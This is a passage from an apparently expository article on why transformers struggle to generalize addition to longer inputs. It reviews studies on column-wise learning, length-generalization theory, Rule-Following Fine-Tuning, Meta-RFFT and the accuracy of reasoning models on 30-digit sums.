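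The zero score on held-out pairs of units digits also indicates that the program stores separate addition facts for each column. If 7 + 8 is missing from the units column, it still occurs in the tens column of other sums, but the program evidently doesn't reuse it. Such a program would also fail on three-digit sums, because two-digit sums contain no additions in the hundreds column. The claim that the training data contain every fact needed for longer sums holds only for a learner that applies the same facts in every column.

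Carries also affect the order in which a network learns the digits of a sum. Zhao, Uppaal and colleagues (2026), in *Shattered Compositionality*, trained transformers with 10.6 million weights on a million sums of four numbers below 1,000. The networks learned the highest digit of the answer first and the units last, even when they had to write the answer in reverse. A person would start with the units, since carries move from right to left.

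The explanation is that some digits are easier to learn from the data than others. Large numbers usually have large totals, so the leading digits of the numbers help to predict the leading digit of the answer. But the last digit of the total is unrelated to the last digit of any one of the four numbers, because the other three make every result equally likely. The two are related only if the carry out of the units column is known. Zhao and colleagues suggest that networks learn about carries from the higher digits and can then learn the lower ones. When they stopped training the network on the thousands digit, its error rate on the three lower digits stayed near 90%, the rate expected from random guessing.

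This supports their view that the network first learns correlations rather than the steps of the school method. It doesn't settle how the trained network adds, because a network can learn the parts of a procedure in one order and use them in another.

### A preference for rules that ignore extra digits

*Low-Dimension-to-High-Dimension Generalization And Its Implications for Length Generalization* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2025) explains more generally why short examples can't determine what to do with long ones. It treats each column as a separate dimension of the problem. Three-digit training sums cover only three dimensions, so they don't show how a fourth column affects the answer.

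Suppose one learner adds all the columns and another adds only the last three. Both fit the training data, but for 1234 + 1111 the first answers 2345 and the second 345. Let F be the set of all functions that agree with the training data. Chen and colleagues prove that any two rules c₁ and c₂ in this set do equally well on average:

$$\sum_{f \in F} \mathbb{E}_x\left[\ell(c_1(x), f(x))\right] = \sum_{f \in F} \mathbb{E}_x\left[\ell(c_2(x), f(x))\right]$$

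Here f is a possible true function, x is a test input of any permitted length, and ℓ measures the error. A learner can therefore do better than chance on longer inputs only if it is biased towards the right kind of rule, such as one that treats all columns alike.

A preference for simple functions can be the wrong bias for longer inputs. In the version of the problem with bits, the extra positions are always 1 during training, like the frozen bit in the minimum-degree experiments, so a network with the minimum-degree bias will tend to leave them out of its formula. Chen and colleagues also prove, for simplified attention networks, that a network's design affects which functions count as simple. Encoding the distance between positions, instead of each position's absolute number, can make the correct rule the simpler one. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2025) connect the same kind of encoding with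 addition, where the procedure stays the same if every digit moves one column to the left.

This kind of theory can explain why a design might help, but it doesn't show that the design will be enough. In the experiment with the very small transformer, two designs that built in more of the structure of addition improved the model's predictions of single characters in padded sums, but it still got almost every whole answer wrong.

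Chen and colleagues cite work by Jelassi and colleagues in which including a tiny fraction of long sequences in training greatly improved length generalization. They suggest that a few five-digit sums would prevent a model from learning to ignore everything beyond the third digit. Adding these sums could also test for case-based reasoning, because a handful of them can't provide close neighbours for the billions of others. If accuracy improves on all five-digit sums, the model was probably choosing the wrong rule before. If it improves only on sums that resemble the new examples, the model is relying on cases.

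### Reciting the rule for 59 + 13

If short examples don't determine the rule, one solution is to write the rule down. Hu and colleagues do this in a method they call Rule-Following Fine-Tuning. Each training prompt contains an addition problem and a short Python program for column addition. The model learns to write out the program's execution step by step, reciting each line before applying it and then recording how the variables change.

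For 59 + 13, the program stores the numbers as lists of digits, [5, 9] and [1, 3]. It goes through the same lines once for each column:

| Line of the program | Units column | Tens column |
|---|---|---|
| Take the last digit of the first number | 9, leaving [5] | 5, leaving an empty list |
| Take the last digit of the second number | 3, leaving [1] | 1, leaving an empty list |
| total = digit1 + digit2 + carry | 9 + 3 + 0 = 12 | 5 + 1 + 1 = 7 |
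| Put the last digit of the total in front of the result | [2] | [7, 2] |
| Update the carry | 1 | 0 |

Both lists are now empty and there is no carry left, so the loop ends and the answer is 72. An ordinary scratchpad contains the same arithmetic with less explanation. Its line for the units column would read "added 9+3+0=2", so the model has to learn from examples that the 0 is the incoming carry.

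Hu and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7B on at least 150,000 sums of numbers with one to five digits. The model scored about 91% on nine-digit sums with rule-following and less than 40% with a scratchpad. After rule-following training on only 100 examples, GPT-3.5 scored more than 95% on twelve-digit sums, over 40 percentage points higher than with a scratchpad.

An example with a recited program is much longer than one with a scratchpad, so 100 of them contain more text to learn from than 100 scratchpad examples. But this doesn't seem to explain the whole advantage, since GPT-3.5 did worse with 5,000 scratchpad examples than with 100 rule-following ones. GPT-3.5 could also add to some extent before this training. It scored 46.2% on fifteen-digit sums when it answered directly. With only 100 training examples, the scratchpad did worse than direct answers. Hu and colleagues suggest that the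 scratchpad disrupted the model's existing method, which starts with the highest digit.

The small number of examples suggests that pretraining contributed a lot. If lengths from one to five digits were equally common, 100 sums would contain about 380 column steps. That is fewer than two for each of the 200 column facts, so some facts would almost certainly be missing. GPT-3.5 must have learned most single-digit sums in pretraining, and probably how Python works as well. Fine-tuning trained it to carry out a familiar procedure in a reliable format.

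### Errors in taking a digit off the list

According to Hu and colleagues, the models always chose the right line of the program, and the remaining errors came from carrying out a basic operation wrongly, usually one other than addition. For example, "pop" removes the last item from a list, so it should turn [9, 0, 7, 6, 9, 3, 7] into [9, 0, 7, 6, 9, 3], but in rare cases the model removed the 3 as well.

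Such slips would lower accuracy on long sums even if each step were equally reliable, but Llama-2's accuracy fell further than that would explain. It scored 99.6% on six-digit sums and 91% on nine-digit sums, whereas the same error rate per column would have given about 99.4% on nine-digit sums. The steps themselves must have become less reliable as the lists grew. The numbers to be added in the fine-tuning data had at most five digits, so the procedure still required the model to copy longer lists than it had been trained on.

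Skipping a digit is different from failing to find similar sums. A person who knows the rule for addition may also skip a digit when adding two long numbers on paper.

### Is the model following the rule in its prompt?

Hu and colleagues removed parts of the method one at a time to see which ones mattered. Accuracy dropped most when the model no longer recited each line of the program. It also dropped considerably without the short descriptions of the steps, such as "Initialize Result and Carry", and somewhat without the current values of the variables. Removing the program from the prompt made little difference and sometimes helped, possibly because it shortened the text.

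In that last experiment the model still had to write out the rule as it worked, so it must have memorized the rule during fine-tuning. This makes "rule-following" a slightly misleading name. The results show that a model can learn to write out a general procedure and apply it to longer inputs, but not that it reads the procedure from the prompt. To test this, an experimenter could change the program in the prompt to add in base 9, without further training. A model that follows its prompt should switch to base 9, while one that has memorized the program would keep adding in base 10.

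Experiments without fine-tuning come closer to testing whether models use a rule in the prompt. Hu and colleagues gave GPT-3.5 five worked examples in three formats: direct answers, scratchpads and recited rules. On base-10 addition, GPT-3.5 did worse with recited rules than with direct answers, presumably because it already had a method that worked. On base-9 addition, it still did well with recited rules but much worse than in base 10 with the other two formats. A written rule seems to help most when the model has no good method of its own. This agrees with the experiments on invented languages, in which some models applied rules they were very unlikely to have seen before.

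### The missing test with a removed square

Hu and colleagues showed that models used case-based reasoning by removing a square of sums from the training data, but they tested their remedy only on longer inputs. For the longer sums, the model had to repeat familiar column steps more often. With the square removed, the scratchpad version of GPT-2 had to carry out steps it had never seen, such as 4 + 4 + 1, and it failed on two triangles of sums.

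Reciting a program may not help a model with a step it hasn't seen in training. The line "total = digit1 + digit2 + carry" specifies which numbers to add, but the model still has to compute that 4 + 4 + 1 is 9. Llama-2's training sums would have contained every column step many times, so the length test can't show how the model would handle an unseen one. It is therefore still unclear whether Rule-Following Fine-Tuning would remove the triangles.

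An easy way to find out would be to repeat the scratchpad experiment with recited rules. The experimenter could replace the digits with letters, as in the base-9 experiment with Llama-2, to stop a pretrained model from using single-digit sums it has already learned. A program that adds the two digits first and then the carry would also be worth trying, because 4 + 4 and 8 + 1 both still occur in the training data.

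### Learning to follow new rules

Rule-Following Fine-Tuning must be repeated for each new task. In *Beyond Single-Task*, Hu, Kang and colleagues (2025) tried to teach the general skill of following rules first. Their method, Meta-RFFT, trains a model on written rules for many tasks, then adapts it to a new one. The final version of their dataset has 86 tasks, including code execution, number processing and logic puzzles.

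The first version of the paper, *Training Large Language Models to be Better Rule Followers* (2025), covers 88 tasks and describes the training in detail. The researchers first trained Qwen2.5 models with 7 billion and 32 billion weights on 76 of the tasks, with inputs of length 1 to 15. For each of the other 12 tasks, they then trained the models on 5,000 examples of length 1 to 5 and tested them on lengths up to 30. "Length" means whatever determines the number of repetitions, such as how many digits a number has or how many people are in a coin-flipping puzzle.

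The 32-billion-parameter model lost very little accuracy even at length 30. The smaller model's accuracy declined gradually, but it did better than models trained only on the new task. In the final version, the larger model scored 95% on 30-digit addition, a task not included in its first stage of training.

The step from 5 digits to 30 makes the extrapolation look larger than it was. The model had already carried out loops of up to 15 repetitions on other tasks, so 30 was twice the greatest length in its fine-tuning, not six times. The result is still valid, since the model had to transfer what it had learned about long loops to addition. But the earlier practice with long loops helps explain it, and an analysis of the errors supports this explanation. Models without the first stage often stopped a loop too early or never left it. The first stage made them much better at completing the right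 number of repetitions.

Two further checks make it less likely that the models had only learned to fit the format. When the researchers stopped training on a new task early, models with the first stage fitted the short examples less well than fully trained models without it, but did better on longer inputs. The first stage had used code, yet its advantage remained on one task when the researchers replaced the Python program with rules in plain English. With extra training on artificial programs assembled from random pieces, the smaller model could follow many new rules after a single worked example in the prompt.

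These results are better evidence of a general ability to follow rules than the earlier results on addition alone. But the one-shot tests included a correct worked example with the rule, and nobody changed the rule while keeping the example the same. The experiments did not remove particular column steps either, so the question about the triangles also remains open.

### Other ways to reach longer inputs

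Training on other tasks can also help a model handle longer inputs. In *Extrapolation by Association*, Cai, Lee and colleagues (2025) trained a transformer on short examples of one task and longer examples of a related one. The model could then handle longer inputs on the first task too. Transfer was greater when both tasks used the same attention heads, which suggests that the tasks shared part of a procedure. In *Length Generalization via Auxiliary Tasks*, Awasthi et al. (2025) report large improvements on sorting and reversing sequences from training a model on suitable extra tasks at the same time.

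Both methods, like Meta-RFFT, depend on the right additional data. If removing the longer related task makes a model fail, its success depended on particular training examples, but ones from a different task. Those examples probably taught the network how to continue a procedure on longer inputs. They are hardly similar cases in the way that 41 + 57 is similar to 42 + 57.

A model can also produce its own longer examples. Huang, Wen and colleagues prove in *Transformers Learn Chain-of-Thought Reasoning with Length Generalization* that, for certain problems, a transformer can learn to handle longer inputs by training repeatedly on its own solutions. *Generalizing Reasoning Problems to Longer Lengths* defines a class of problems for which written intermediate steps can guarantee success on longer inputs. Proofs like these show that transformers can generalize in length under stated conditions,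 but not that a particular language model meets those conditions.

### Reasoning models and 30-digit sums

Models that write out long reasoning before they answer could in principle add by columns without special training. Hu, Kang and colleagues compared their model with two of them on 30-digit addition:

| Model | Accuracy | Equivalent error rate per column |
|---|---|---|
| Meta-RFFT, 32 billion weights | 95% | 0.2% |
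| DeepSeek-R1, 671 billion weights | 72% | 1.1% |
| QwQ-32B | 32% | 3.7% |

The last column of the table gives the error rate per digit position that would produce each score if a model added position by position and its mistakes were independent. DeepSeek-R1's score is consistent with using this method but getting about one position in 90 wrong, so it is only weak evidence that the model lacked a rule for addition. The comparison also favours Meta-RFFT, which had just trained on about 5,000 short sums in a format designed for this purpose.

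DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B date from early 2025, and there seem to be no published results on the same test for the leading reasoning models of late 2026. Testing them would require blocking calculators and code execution, since a model with either tool can get every digit right without doing the column addition itself. The written working would be as important as the score, because a wrong answer caused by one miscopied digit in an otherwise correct column addition would show that the model had a rule but made a mistake in applying it.
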